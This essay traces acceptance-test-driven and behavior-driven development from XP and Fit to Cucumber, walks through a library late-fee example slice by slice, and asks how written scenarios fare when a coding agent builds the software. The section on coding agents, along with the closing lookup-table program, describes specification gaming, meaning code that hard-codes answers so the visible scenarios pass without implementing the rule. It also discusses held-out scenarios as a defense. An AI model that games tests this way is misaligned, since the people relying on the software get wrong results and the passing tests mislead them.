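# Acceptance-Test-Driven and Behavior-Driven Development, and Whether They Work with AI Coding Agents

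## What are acceptance-test-driven and behavior-driven development?

Acceptance-test-driven development (ATDD) and behavior-driven development (BDD) are two closely related ways of building software from examples. Before anyone writes code for a new piece of functionality, the people who want it and the people who will build it agree on concrete cases of what it should do. They turn those cases into tests, and the programmers then work until the tests pass. A case for a payroll program might look like this:

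> Given Bob earns $12 an hour
> When he works 40 hours in one week
> Then he receives $480 on Friday evening

Robert C. Martin, a programmer known as Uncle Bob, introduced readers to the practice with almost exactly this example in *The Truth about BDD* (Uncle Bob, 2008). A payroll clerk can read the three lines and object that wages go out on Thursdays. A programmer learns from them what to build, and with a little connecting code, a tool can run them against the finished program and report a pass or a fail. Practitioners call one such example of behavior a scenario. It has a starting situation, an event and an expected result, and this three-part form is called Given-When-Then. Martin reads the form as describing a state transition, where "Given" gives the system's current state, "When" supplies an event, and "Then" describes the state that should follow.

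Bob's scenario is also an acceptance test, which checks, in terms the customer understands, whether a piece of software does what the customer asked for. A unit test, which programmers write mostly for themselves, checks a single function or class. Test-driven development (TDD) usually uses unit tests. The programmer writes a small failing test, writes the code that passes it, tidies the code, and repeats. ATDD applies the same order to whole pieces of functionality, so the team agrees on the acceptance tests and writes them before building. According to Agile Alliance's glossary entry *Acceptance Test Driven Development (ATDD)*, the tests come out of a discussion among "three amigos": one who knows the customer's problem, one who knows how to build a solution, and a tester who asks "what about…?". Teams automate the tests "in some cases".

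BDD is a form of test-first development that describes behavior in the language of the business, usually as scenarios. Specification by example is the broader practice of using examples to specify how a system should behave. An executable specification is a statement of requirements that a tool can run against the software to get a pass or a fail.

These names overlap so much that practitioners do not keep them apart. Agile Alliance lists BDD and specification by example as other names for ATDD, and *Specification by Example*, from the large-scale agile framework LeSS, uses its title term interchangeably with ATDD. When InfoQ's *Virtual Panel* asked four well-known practitioners to define the terms, their answers differed slightly. Matt Wynne, a developer of the BDD tool Cucumber, thought that ATDD and BDD had arisen at about the same time on opposite sides of the Atlantic and were much the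 same in practice. The consultant Liz Keogh avoids the word "specification" because she finds that it leads people to stop questioning the examples.

These approaches differ mostly in emphasis. ATDD stresses the test and its timing, BDD stresses the wording, and specification by example stresses the process of finding good examples. If the team automates the examples, it ends up with an executable specification. In all of these approaches, the specification grows one slice at a time. A slice is a thin piece of functionality that a user could notice, and the team specifies and builds it before specifying the next one.

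### From customer tests to Cucumber

The idea that customers should own some of the tests comes from Extreme Programming (XP), a method that took shape in the late 1990s. Jeffries's *What is Extreme Programming?* describes a business representative, "the Customer", who sits with the team every day, and each small release has to pass all the tests the Customer has defined. TDD developed in the same community. According to Agile Alliance's *Agile Glossary*, Kent Beck wrote a testing framework for the Smalltalk language in 1994, a 1998 article on XP mentioned that its programmers usually wrote the test first, and Beck's book on TDD followed in 2003. Beck also proposed the term "acceptance test" in a mailing-list poll in April 2000, according to the C2 Wiki's *Acceptance Test* page; some in XP later preferred "customer test".

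InformIT's *Using Acceptance Tests in Extreme Programming* tells customers that they need to test only the things they want to work. It also tells them to insist on automated tests as a right, because XP lets them change their minds at any time, so the code changes fast, and only repeatable tests can show that old functions still work. It warns against letting an expert judge the program's output by looking it over, because wrong numbers are easy to accept when they look plausible. It is far safer to write down the expected answer beforehand, even if someone has to work it out by hand.

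But few customers can write automated tests, so Ward Cunningham designed a tool to help them, Fit (the Framework for Integrated Test). *FIT for testing* (2002) introduced it as an answer to one of the more difficult parts of XP. In Fit, an example is a row in a table, which customers could prepare in Word or Excel. A payroll table might have columns for the hourly wage, the hours and the expected pay, with 12, 40 and 480 in one employee's row. Fit feeds the inputs to the program, compares the result with the expected value, and colors the cell green if they match and red if they don't. *Fit* (2005), a release note by the project's coordinator, James Shore, described the tool as both an aid to collaboration on requirements and a testing framework. Cunningham's conference tutorial, *Test-Driven Development with "fit", the Framework for Integrated Test*, likewise presented the tests as a way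 both to guide the programming and to check the result. Martin saw Fit in 2002 and built FitNesse with his colleagues as a platform for running it. Beck's 2003 book dismissed ATDD as impractical, but according to Agile Alliance, the popularity of Fit and FitNesse made it accepted practice within a year or so.

Dan North started from a different problem. He was teaching TDD as a consultant at the software company ThoughtWorks, and he recalls in *Behavior Modification* (North, 2006) that programmers kept asking where to start, what to test, how much to test at once and what to call the tests. A colleague, Chris Stevenson, had written a small utility that removed the word "test" from test names and printed the rest as plain text, so that "testFindsCustomerById" became "finds customer by id". Programmers began to write names that made real sentences, and when they used the vocabulary of the business,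 business people could follow the printout. North then adopted the convention of starting each name with "should", which he liked because it left room to question whether the code really should behave that way. A failing test might mean a bug, but it might also mean that the behavior had moved elsewhere in the program, or that nobody wanted it any more and the test should be deleted.

He came to think that most misunderstandings of TDD came from the word "test". Saying "behavior" instead resolved many of the questions, including what to call a test and how much it should cover. The test's name is a sentence describing the next behavior of interest, and the test covers only what fits in that sentence. At the end of 2003 he began writing JBehave, a replacement for the standard Java testing tool JUnit, and removed every reference to testing from it.

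BDD began as TDD with a better vocabulary. It became a way of stating requirements late in 2004, when the business analyst Chris Matts heard North describe it and remarked that it sounded just like analysis. The two set out to give analysts, testers, programmers and the business a common language, an idea from Eric Evans's book *Domain-Driven Design*, and developed the Given-When-Then template as part of that work. North illustrated the template with a customer requesting cash from a cash machine. If the account is in credit, the machine should debit it, dispense the money and return the card. If the account is overdrawn past its limit, the machine should show a rejection message, keep the money and still return the card. Both scenarios share the same event and one starting condition, a valid card. North saw that each fragment of a scenario was small enough to match a piece of code, which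 a programmer could write once and reuse.

The narrower meaning of BDD remained in use. North's *There's more to BDD than evolving TDD* describes the programmer Dave Astels as an influential promoter of BDD who took little interest in capturing requirements or in how testers and analysts work together. This is one reason two people can both claim to be doing BDD when one means a style of unit testing and the other means a way of agreeing on what a system should do.

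Cucumber introduced many people to the wider meaning. North had written a scenario runner for RSpec, a testing tool for Ruby, but according to Cucumber's early documentation, it required people to write their stories in Ruby. Astels and David Chelimsky, who led the RSpec project, then made it possible to write scenarios in natural language. In 2008 Aslak Hellesøy extracted the part of RSpec that read Given-When-Then sentences and built Cucumber around it. In the InfoQ interview *BDD Tool Cucumber is 10 Years Old* (2018), he says that his wife suggested the name for no particular reason, and that he then named the scenario language Gherkin to distinguish it from the tool. Gherkin is ordinary English (or another human language) with a little added structure. Programmers write a step definition for each kind of sentence, which is the code that connects it to the software. A scenario can also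 serve as a template for a table of values, which brought back something very like Cunningham's red and green rows. Users downloaded Cucumber 20 million times in 2017.

Gojko Adzic, a consultant, gave this family of practices its most inclusive name with his 2011 book *Specification by Example*, which draws on more than 50 case studies, from small web startups to large financial institutions. The process patterns in Manning's table of contents for the book start well before any test, with deriving the scope of the work from business goals. The team then specifies collaboratively, chooses examples, runs automated validation frequently, and keeps evolving a documentation system. Adzic told the InfoQ panel that he liked the name because it carried the least baggage, and that terms containing the word "test" tended to mislead teams.

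### Shared understanding or automated tests?

The dispute over names reflects a disagreement about purpose. Keogh thinks the purpose of these practices is shared understanding. Her *Behavior-Driven Development* (2013) says that a team that automates scenarios with Cucumber but never talks to anyone isn't doing BDD. She considers discussing scenarios without writing them down or automating them a shallow kind of BDD that still benefits a team considerably. She says the practice decays when one side gets bored with talking. If the analysts start writing scenarios alone, the developers go back to misunderstanding them, and if the developers write them alone, they deliver the wrong thing. Her *Using BDD with Legacy Systems* ranks having conversations above capturing them, and capturing them above automating them. Wynne similarly told the panel that a team can get half the benefit of BDD with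 no automation, though this is a coach's rule of thumb that nobody measured.

Ron Jeffries, an early XP practitioner, defends automated tests in a reply to Shore, who had lost his enthusiasm for Fit by 2010. Shore's *The Problems With Acceptance Testing* (2010) still recommends getting concrete examples from customers when a topic is complex, but no longer recommends running them with a tool like Fit, which in his experience was more trouble than it was worth. Jeffries's reply, *Initial Remarks*, agrees that Fit is a pain to use and that examples are the best way to communicate a complex requirement. But he worries about regression, because a change to code that no automated test covers, or to anything that code relies on, can break it without anyone noticing. He concludes that automated tests of whole stories are "the simplest and most certain way to prevent defects" in those stories later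 on. He bets that most such defects result from a missing story test, though he would like to see the statistics. On one of his own projects, the customer almost never looked at the tests but was satisfied to know that someone was running them. They were useful as a check even though she learned nothing new about the requirements from them.

The two positions are compatible in practice, and many teams want both benefits. *Effective Behavior Driven Development* (Rose, 2026), a recent statement of the method, includes a collaborative search for examples, followed by writing scenarios and then automating them. The sharper disagreement is about how much a written scenario can convey without the people who wrote it. Martin (2013), in *A.T. FAIL!*, recalls that the goal of acceptance tests was a formal language in which the business could state requirements so exactly that developers could not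 misunderstand them. On that view, the document itself conveys the requirements, and it makes little sense for programmers to write it. North thinks no document can do this. When Sabourin (2019), in *How to manage and maintain feature files*, asked a BDD discussion group how organizations look after their scenario files, North eventually answered that written requirements are incomplete by definition, because the writer and the reader each fill them in with their own assumptions. He had done most of his own BDD with ordinary testing tools, and treated readable scenarios as output the build should produce as evidence for stakeholders, and seldom as input files.

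A team of people can tolerate the difference, because a programmer who was in the room remembers why the example was about Friday, and one who wasn't can ask. A good scenario file should be enough for almost any competent builder if Martin is right, but if North is right, the file is a poor substitute for the conversation, and a builder who has only the file will have to guess.

### What changes when the builder is a coding agent

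A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports that the task is done. By default, it takes no part in the discussion that produces the scenarios. It gets the written scenarios and can usually run them as tests repeatedly while it works.

That makes the scenario an oracle, the software testing term for whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. Human teams have other oracles, such as the clerk who knows what Bob should earn, but an agent working alone may have only the scenarios it can see. Suppose it writes a payroll function that returns 480 when the wage is 12 and the hours are 40, but gives no sensible result for other inputs. Bob's scenario would still pass. Satisfying the stated check without doing what was wanted is called specification gaming, or reward hacking in many papers on coding agents. An agent that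 multiplies wage by hours for everyone, and so gets overtime wrong, is not gaming the specification, because the scenario's three lines don't cover overtime.

One defense is to hold back some of the scenarios. The agent can read or run a visible scenario while it works, but it can do neither with a held-out scenario, which someone else uses afterwards to judge the result. A held-out scenario in which an employee earns $15 an hour and works 30 hours would expose the fake payroll function. But every held-out scenario is also a piece of the requirement that the agent never reads, and the founders of ATDD and BDD wrote scenarios so that the builder would read them. A scenario that informs a human colleague is also a target for an agent, which may only have to pass it to finish the task. Do practices designed to help people understand one another still produce the right software under those conditions?

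## How does one slice go from a conversation to working code?

Suppose a small library wants its software to charge members for late returns. The fee is 0.20 a day, a book up to 2 days late is free, and no fee goes above 5.00. A competent programmer could code this rule in five minutes, but would have to guess whether a book 3 days late is charged for all 3 days or only for the third.

A BDD team works through each slice in three activities. In discovery, people talk through examples. In formulation, they write the agreed examples as scenarios. In automation, programmers connect the scenarios to the software and build until they pass. Cucumber School's *Discovering BDD*, a course from the makers of Cucumber, teaches the activities in that order and in rapid iterations, so a team finishes all three for one small slice before starting the next. Many teams start with the code, add a scenario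 afterwards and discover the edge cases when someone tries the feature by hand, which the course calls doing everything backwards.

### Discovery

The librarian, a developer and a tester meet to discuss the fee. Matt Wynne's technique for this meeting, Example Mapping, needs only index cards in four colors. As he explains in Cucumber's *Introducing Example Mapping* (2015), the group writes the story (a short note of something a user wants) on a yellow card and each rule it already knows on a blue one. Each example goes on a green card under the rule it illustrates, and each question that nobody in the room can answer goes on a red one.

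For the library, the yellow card reads "charge for late returns", and three blue cards hold the daily rate, the free days and the cap. The developer asks for an example of the daily rate. The librarian answers that a book 5 days late costs 1.00, and that example goes on a green card.

The meeting is useful when somebody questions an example. In *Example mapping*, Rose suggests prompts such as "Is that always true?" and "What would happen if…?" In a dialogue from Cucumber School, a messaging service charges credits to users who shout the word "buy". The tester asks whether "buyer" counts. The product owner decides that only the whole word does, so the group now has a new rule. Then the tester asks what happens if a user with 10 credits shouts "buy" three times and runs out. The product owner doesn't know, so the developer writes the question on a red card and they carry on.

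Without someone in the tester's role, people tend to write cases where everything goes well. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) lists this focus on "happy paths" among the weaknesses of hand-written scenarios, along with quality that depends heavily on the writer.

Wynne keeps the examples rough at this stage. He names them like episodes of *Friends* ("The one where the customer forgot his receipt") and generally advises against typing Gherkin in the meeting. If the outcome of an example is unclear, he counts it as a question, and he would rather write it down than listen to everyone's opinion on the answer.

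The cards also give a rough picture of whether the story is ready. Many red cards mean that the group still has much to learn, or that the person who knows the answers isn't there. Many blue cards mean that the story is too big. A few rules with no examples under them may mean either that the story is simple or that nobody has thought about it hard enough. Wynne allows about 25 minutes, a figure from his coaching, and then takes a thumb vote on whether to start building.

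### Cutting a thin slice

The team doesn't need to start with all three rules. Wynne finds that rules are natural places to split a story. Here, slice 1 covers the charge of 0.20 a day, slice 2 adds the free days, and slice 3 adds the cap.

A slice has to run through the whole application for a user to notice it. If the team instead built the database table for fees in the first week, the calculation in the second and the screen for the returns desk in the third, the librarian would have nothing to try until week three, and a misunderstanding about the free days could go unnoticed until then. After slice 1, the librarian can take back a late book and see a fee. The library couldn't open with that version, since it would charge a member who was one day late, but Cucumber School advises teams to defer rules even when the result isn't good enough to ship yet.

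The first slice of a new project also needs setup that later slices don't. An end-to-end test requires an automated way to build, deploy and test the system, and a new project doesn't have one yet. Steve Freeman and Nat Pryce warn in their chapter *Kick-Starting the Test-Driven Cycle* (O'Reilly) that setting this up is a lot of work to do before the team can see its first test fail. That is a good reason to keep the behavior in slice 1 as simple as possible.

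The team writes scenarios for only one of the three slices now, even though everyone is in the room. In *Canon TDD*, Kent Beck counts the equivalent of writing them all at once as a mistake. He tells programmers to list the cases they can think of in plain words, turn exactly one into a runnable test, make it pass along with all the earlier tests, and return to the list. If they convert the whole list first, getting the first test to pass may change their minds about something all the other tests depend on, and they then have to rewrite those tests. The library's other two rules stay on their cards for the same reason.

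### Formulation

The developer and the tester now write slice 1 as a scenario:

```gherkin
Feature: Late fees

  Scenario: Book is 5 days late
    Given Maya has a book on loan
    When she returns it 5 days late
    Then she owes 1.00
```

O'Reilly's *Formalizing Examples into Scenarios* describes finding examples in the meeting as divergent, because the group wants to explore as many directions as it can, and wording them as convergent, because the team has to settle on one precise set of words. Teams that rush to the wording cut the exploration short. In an established team, Wynne prefers to let the product person skip the writing and comment on the draft. If the librarian would have worded these lines differently, the conversation didn't get everything across.

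The same example could also have come out like this:

```gherkin
  Scenario: Late fee
    Given I log in as "desk1"
    And I click "Returns"
    And I type "5" into "Days late"
    When I click "Submit"
    Then "FeeLabel" should contain "1.00"
```

Both versions check the same fee, but the second fails if a designer renames the Submit button, even though the library still charges the right amount. Testers call such a test brittle. A librarian would also struggle to find the rule among the clicks. In *Acceptance Testing for Continuous Delivery*, Farley blames this breakage on tests that are too tightly coupled to the system, and wants a test to state what the system does and leave out how. He moves the clicks into a layer of code that all the tests share, so when the screen changes, programmers can repair that layer and leave the tests alone.

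In *Writing better BDD scenarios*, Rose (2022) rewrites a scenario for registering a user name that is already taken. The original has eight steps and includes a web address, two form fields and a button. The rewrite has three steps: Marvin is already a registered user, a customer registers as "Marvin", and the customer sees an error. Rose's rules of thumb are to illustrate one rule per scenario, use a single When, stay within five steps, use concrete data, and leave out clicks and form fields.

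Limiting each scenario to one rule matters most when something breaks. Automation Panda's *BDD 101 Writing Good Gherkin* (2017) traces the long, click-by-click style to traditional test scripts, which follow a path through the system and touch several behaviors. When such a script fails, somebody has to work out which behavior is at fault. If the team had put the daily rate, the free days and the cap into one scenario, they would know from a failure only that something about late fees was wrong.

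### Automation

If the developer runs Cucumber at this point, it reports three undefined steps and prints a skeleton for each missing step definition, which the developer fills in. This is the one for the When line, in JavaScript:

```javascript
When('she returns it {int} days late', function (days) {
  this.maya.returnBook(days)
})
```

Cucumber compares each step, without its keyword, with the patterns in the step definitions and runs the code under the pattern that matches. The `{int}` stands for any whole number, so Cucumber passes the 5 in the sentence to the function as `days`. The step definition for the Given line creates Maya as a member with a book on loan. The one for the Then line compares the amount she owes with the amount in the scenario. Since the numbers are in the sentences, not in this code, the same three definitions will work for every later scenario about late fees.

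There is no `maya` object with a `returnBook` method yet. The developer has written the call they would like to make, and so has made a first design decision from the point of view of the code that will use it. Cucumber School works the same way, using each error message to decide what to write next. The developer creates an empty class when the class is missing, and adds a method that does nothing when the method is missing. Eventually, only the fee is missing, and the scenario fails because Maya owes 0.00 when she should owe 1.00.

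The developer wants to see that failure because a step definition that checks nothing is easy to write, and a scenario built on it would pass whatever the software did. The course's rule is never to trust an automated test that you haven't seen fail.

The step definitions determine how much of the system the scenario tests. These call the program's objects directly. Others could drive a web browser, which would also check whether the fee appears on the screen but would take longer to run. A team can also start with one kind and move to another. North first ran his fragments against mocks, simple stand-ins for parts of the system, and replaced each mock as he built the real part. By the time a scenario was complete, it tested the system from end to end.

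### The double loop

The failing scenario defines what the developer has to achieve, but doesn't break the job into pieces. Even slice 1 needs one part to calculate the fee and another to add it to what Maya owes. The developer builds each part with ordinary TDD. In *Test-Driven Development*, Beck (2002) calls its three steps red, green and refactor. To get to green quickly, he permits "committing whatever sins necessary", because the developer tidies the code in the next step.

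These small cycles take place inside a larger one. The scenario starts red, stays red while the developer works through one unit test after another, and turns green when the last part is in place. Practitioners call this double-loop TDD, or outside-in TDD. According to Shore's *AoAD2 Practice*, the inner loop confirms the programmer's intentions every few minutes, and sometimes every 20 to 30 seconds. The outer loop might take a day for a real feature. A Packt textbook describes the outer test as an executable definition of "done" and says the developer should first check that it fails only because the behavior is missing.

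The two kinds of test find different faults. According to Leanpub's *Overview of Outside-In TDD*, a test that runs through several modules can catch mistakes in how they fit together, but its failure doesn't show which module is at fault. If a unit test of the fee calculation fails, the developer knows to look at the calculation, but that test would still pass if the code never added the fee to Maya's account. For something as small as this fee, a developer might reasonably skip the unit tests. According to ACCU's *An Introduction to Test Driven Development*, programmers following Freeman and Pryce's method start from acceptance tests and write smaller ones only when the level of detail requires them or the acceptance tests become too cumbersome.

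### From a constant to a rule

The developer's first unit test states that the fee for 5 days is 100 cents. (The program counts in cents because JavaScript computes 3 × 0.20 as 0.6000000000000001, which isn't equal to 0.60.) This code passes it:

```javascript
function lateFee(daysLate) {
  return 100
}
```

Once `returnBook` adds that amount to what Maya owes, the scenario passes too. The function is useless as a fee calculator because it charges 1.00 whether a book is a day late or a year late. Beck still recommends this step, which he calls "fake it". In his own example, he passes a test that five dollars equals five dollars by writing a method that always returns `true`. *TDD Heuristics* (2021), from QWAN, a firm that teaches TDD, even recommends that programmers cheat this way whenever they can get away with it.

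Returning a constant first lets the developer confirm within seconds that the test, the step definitions and the function are connected properly, before any arithmetic is involved. The constant can also expose weak tests. In Cucumber School's example, Lucy should hear whatever Sean shouts, but a method that always returns "free bagels at Sean's" passes the only scenario. The course concludes that if such a poor implementation can pass, the scenarios need work. It adds one in which Sean shouts "Free coffee!", and the constant fails.

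One of Beck's two ways of getting from the constant to a rule is to remove duplication. O'Reilly's *Make It*, a chapter of Beck's book, gives the example of a fake that returns ten dollars for a test that adds five dollars to five dollars. Beck points out that the ten in the program is the five plus five in the test, and he doesn't consider the test finished until he has removed that duplication. In the library example, the 100 is 5 days at 20 cents, so the developer writes `return 5 * 20`, notices that the 5 is the number of days the function received, and changes the line to `return daysLate * 20`.

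The other way is triangulation, in which the developer generalizes only when a second example makes it necessary. The developer adds a unit test that checks that 10 days late costs 200 cents. No constant can pass both tests, and `daysLate * 20` is the simplest code that does. Beck took the name from radio, where two receiving stations can locate a transmitter that one alone could not.

When developers remove duplication, they generalize the code because they know what the number means. No test forces the change, since `return 100` already passes. With triangulation, a failing test forces it. Beck finds triangulation a little odd and uses it only when he is completely unsure how to refactor. If he can see the general solution, he writes it without feeling that he needs another test. He later named the move from the particular case to the general one in a 2025 conference talk and a post, *The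 Generalize Step In TDD*.

Hard-coding an answer is therefore a legitimate first step, but only because the developer intends to generalize it next. The test suite passes either way, whether a developer is about to generalize the code or a coding agent has stopped at the constant. Beck never allows tampering with the test, however. *Canon TDD* lists as mistakes both deleting a test's checks so that it appears to pass and copying the program's output into the expected result, which defeats the double check.

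At the end of slice 1, the regression suite has one scenario, 5 days for 1.00, and it passes.

### Slice 2: the free days

The team takes the blue card for the free days and goes back to discovery. The librarian gives the example of a book 2 days late, which costs nothing. Then the tester asks about 3 days. If the first 2 days are always free, the member pays for one day, which is 0.20. If the 2 days are only a grace period, the member pays for all 3 days, which is 0.60. The librarian's original rule fits both interpretations, so the five-minute programmer would have had to guess.

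The question goes on a red card until the librarian settles it: 3 days cost 0.60. The answer matters for slice 1 as well. Had the librarian said 0.20, a book 5 days late would have cost 0.60 and not 1.00, and the team would have had to correct a scenario that was already passing. The developer and the tester write two new ones:

```gherkin
  Scenario: Book is within the free period
    Given Maya has a book on loan
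    When she returns it 2 days late
    Then she owes 0.00

  Scenario: Book is one day past the free period
    Given Maya has a book on loan
    When she returns it 3 days late
    Then she owes 0.60
```

The 2-day scenario fails because the program charges 0.40. The 3-day scenario passes immediately, which should make the developer suspicious. According to Cucumber School, a scenario that passes as soon as it's written either isn't checking what its author thinks it checks or describes behavior that already exists. Here the behavior already exists, since the program charges for every day. The developer can confirm this by briefly breaking the calculation and watching the scenario fail.

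One new line in the function is enough:

```javascript
function lateFee(daysLate) {
  if (daysLate <= 2) return 0
  return daysLate * 20
}
```

The suite now has three passing scenarios: a fee of 1.00 for 5 days late, no fee for 2 days and 0.60 for 3 days. A developer who had missed the conversation might have subtracted the free days, with `(daysLate - 2) * 20`. The 2-day scenario would have passed, but the 5-day scenario from slice 1 would have failed with a fee of 0.60. A smaller mistake, such as typing `daysLate <= 3`, would fail only the 3-day scenario.

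Beck compares tests to the teeth of a ratchet on a well. Each tooth holds the bucket in place while the programmer rests, and a heavier bucket needs teeth that are closer together.

### Slice 3: the cap

For the last rule, the librarian's example is a book 40 days late. At 0.20 a day the fine would be 8.00, but the member pays 5.00.

```gherkin
  Scenario: Fee reaches the maximum
    Given Maya has a book on loan
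    When she returns it 40 days late
    Then she owes 5.00
```

It fails with 8.00, as it should. The developer could fake this one too, by returning 500 whenever `daysLate` is 40, but the real solution is just as short. The function now returns the daily total or 500 cents, whichever is smaller.

With all four scenarios green, the developer refactors. The numbers 2, 20 and 500 in the code would puzzle whoever opens the file next year, so they get names:

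```javascript
const FREE_DAYS = 2
const CENTS_PER_DAY = 20
const MAXIMUM_FEE = 500

function lateFee(daysLate) {
  if (daysLate <= FREE_DAYS) return 0
  return Math.min(daysLate * CENTS_PER_DAY, MAXIMUM_FEE)
}
```

The developer runs the suite again to check that the tidying changed nothing. The table gives the fee each version of the program would charge in the four scenarios.

| Days late | Agreed fee | Program after slice 1 | Program after slice 2 | Program after slice 3 |
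|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |

Four scenarios for one short function are little work. But the suite grows with every slice, and the team has to run all of it each time and revisit old scenarios whenever the rules change. *PICKLES* (Rodríguez and van den Bos, 2026), which proposes generating tests from more general scenarios, lists the effort of maintaining large suites among the drawbacks of specifying by example. The library's team could add a scenario for every number of days from 1 to 40 and learn almost nothing from most of them. But the four existing scenarios don't cover a book that is 1 day or 26 days late, so a program could pass all four and still charge those members the wrong fee.

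## How much do scenarios settle compared with a full specification or open iteration?

The library's team settled each fee rule just before building it. Instead, the librarian and an analyst could have written down all the rules for fees, reservations, renewals and lost books before anyone wrote code. Or the developer could have built something from only the words "charge for late returns", and the team could have fixed whatever looked wrong when the librarian tried it.

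| | Full specification first | One slice at a time | Build first and react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding, the team decides | Every rule it can think of | Examples for the next slice | A rough goal |
| After seeing the result, it decides | Corrections to the specification | What the next slice is, and whether old examples still hold | Most of the rules |
| For a late change, it must revise | The document and all the code that depends on it | The scenarios that the change contradicts, and their code | The code, with no record of which old behavior anyone wanted |

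A team that writes everything down first can notice contradictions between rules while they are still easy to fix. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, argues that language models remove much of the labor, which is the usual objection to this approach. In this case study of an online-banking transfer service, the specification is written in ordinary language with some light mathematics. A language model reviews it for ambiguity, drafts proofs about it and generates the program, which the model can regenerate whenever the specification changes. Farchi concedes that the proofs cover only the specification and don't establish that the generated code obeys it.

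The people writing a full specification also have to know what they want. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 programming tasks from public requests to software projects. Each task starts with one request and grows in stages. Of the 147 groups of requirements added after the first request, 85 depended on something the user had not yet said or discovered.

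That favors building first. In Marmelab's *Spec-Driven Development* (2025), a developer describes working with a coding agent without a specification, adding small features one by one and correcting the software when the agent misunderstood or the idea turned out badly. The instructions were often short and vague, and some led to dead ends, but the developer didn't mind because trying a simple idea takes little effort.

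Somebody still has to decide whether each result is right. An O'Reilly article on specifying work for agents points out that this person has to repeat the job after every correction, while a test checks the same condition every time. The article suggests that the least total effort lies somewhere between no specification and a complete one. It recommends specifying less for exploratory work, and more for routine data handling or when one agent passes its output to another. This is a practitioner's judgment without measurements, but it fits the older argument for acceptance tests. Martin wrote in 2013 that short iterations limit the damage from a misunderstood requirement to one iteration, but that one iteration is still a lot to lose. By spending five minutes on the 3-day example, the library's team found its misunderstanding before the software reached the returns desk.

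Tools that generate code from specifications don't require a team to write the whole specification first. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, wants the specification to be an explicit, versioned document that changes with the software, since teams very rarely know all their requirements at the start. *Spec-Driven Development and the Return of Big Batch Thinking* (2026) objects to handing an agent a detailed specification for a large part of a system and reviewing all the code at the end. A team can avoid that and still write specifications if each one is small.

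### What a late change costs

Deciding late makes sense only if changing the software late is affordable. Beck called this the technical premise of Extreme Programming. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes a passage in which he accepts that Extreme Programming would be impossible if the cost of changes rose steeply during a project.

The best-known evidence that late changes cost more comes from 1970s studies at IBM, GTE, TRW and Bell Labs. According to O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, they found that a change to a large system after delivery cost about 100 times as much as the same change during the requirements phase. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of the effect to Barry Boehm's 1981 book, which collected those studies, or to his related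 work. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues resolved in a later phase did not consistently take much more effort. All 171 projects used the same development process, promoted by the employer of two of the paper's authors, so the result may not hold for less disciplined teams.

The older data that Menzies and colleagues review suggest that the shape of Boehm's curve depends on what changes. The curve was flatter for small projects. In a million-line missile defense system, design changes took about twice the effort of changes to implementation and tests. In an anecdotal report on a 50-person Extreme Programming project, rework also became expensive as the system grew. Mountain Goat Software's *the cost of change curve is outdated* argues that AI assistance has made working software so cheap to build that Boehm's curve no longer applies, though cheaper code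 doesn't by itself make it easier to find what a change has broken.

Feng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the three ways of working. They gave 12 models the same tasks with the same final requirements and checks. When the agent received all the requirements at the start, it completed 40.3% of the tasks. When the requirements arrived in stages, it completed 51.6%, and when the user also reported failures along the way, it completed 64.1%. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1% under the same three conditions.

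This is good evidence for staging the work but weaker evidence for scenarios, because the staged requests were ordinary messages, not examples that a team had agreed on. The agents given staged requests also got a new attempt with each message, while an agent given everything upfront got only one session, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. Late additions also had a downside. Of the requirements that had worked at one stage and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check.

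### Decisions that don't fit in a slice

Working in slices is riskiest where a decision affects all of them. Suppose that after a dozen slices the librarian mentions that five branches share the same readers and that each must keep lending when the network is down. The fee function still works, but the single database that every slice relied on has to be replaced. At each step, the developer had chosen the simplest storage that passed the tests. *How Much Architecting Is Enough?* warns that managers who minimize architecture because it doesn't directly produce the product often face late rework as a result.

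Security has a similar problem. The rule "No reader may see another reader's fees" applies to every screen and report, including those nobody has built yet. A scenario in which Maya asks for Tom's fees and is refused checks only one screen or report. Scenarios also usually contain too little data to reveal performance problems. A program that searches the library's entire lending history at each return would pass all four late-fee scenarios, because the library has lent only one book in each.

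Some business rules also apply to several slices. If the council decides that children pay no charges, the developer has to find every place where the program applies a charge, and the team has to revisit scenarios that don't specify the reader's age.

A team can reduce these risks by making a few system-wide decisions before the first slice, such as where the data is stored, who may see what and how many loans the program must handle. The O'Reilly article on agents recommends keeping safety constraints, external contracts, non-goals and a few invariants (conditions that must always hold) in writing even after the code exists, and deleting prose that only restates the code. Writing these things down moves the middle course somewhat closer to a full specification, but it can't help with the five branches if nobody thought to ask about them.

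### What four scenarios leave open

Even inside the late fee, the scenarios settle less than they seem to. Treat the program as a function *f* that gives a fee for each number of days late. A scenario is then a pair of an input *x* and an agreed output *y*, and the programs consistent with *n* scenarios form the set

> *C*ₙ = { *f* : *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n* }

A new scenario can remove programs from this set but never add any. In the library example, *C*₄ contains every function that gives the agreed fees for 2, 3, 5 and 40 days.

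If days run only from 0 to 60 and fees only from 0.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.20, there are 61 inputs and 26 possible fees for each. The scenarios fix the fee for 4 inputs and leave 57 free, so 26⁵⁷ functions, or about 4.5 × 10⁸⁰, still satisfy the scenarios. A fifth scenario divides that number by 26.

One of them is a table of the agreed answers:

```javascript
function lateFee(daysLate) {
  const agreed = { 2: 0, 3: 60, 5: 100, 40: 500 }
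  return agreed[daysLate] ?? 0
}
```

It passes every scenario. A reader who is 10 days late should pay 2.00, and this program charges nothing.

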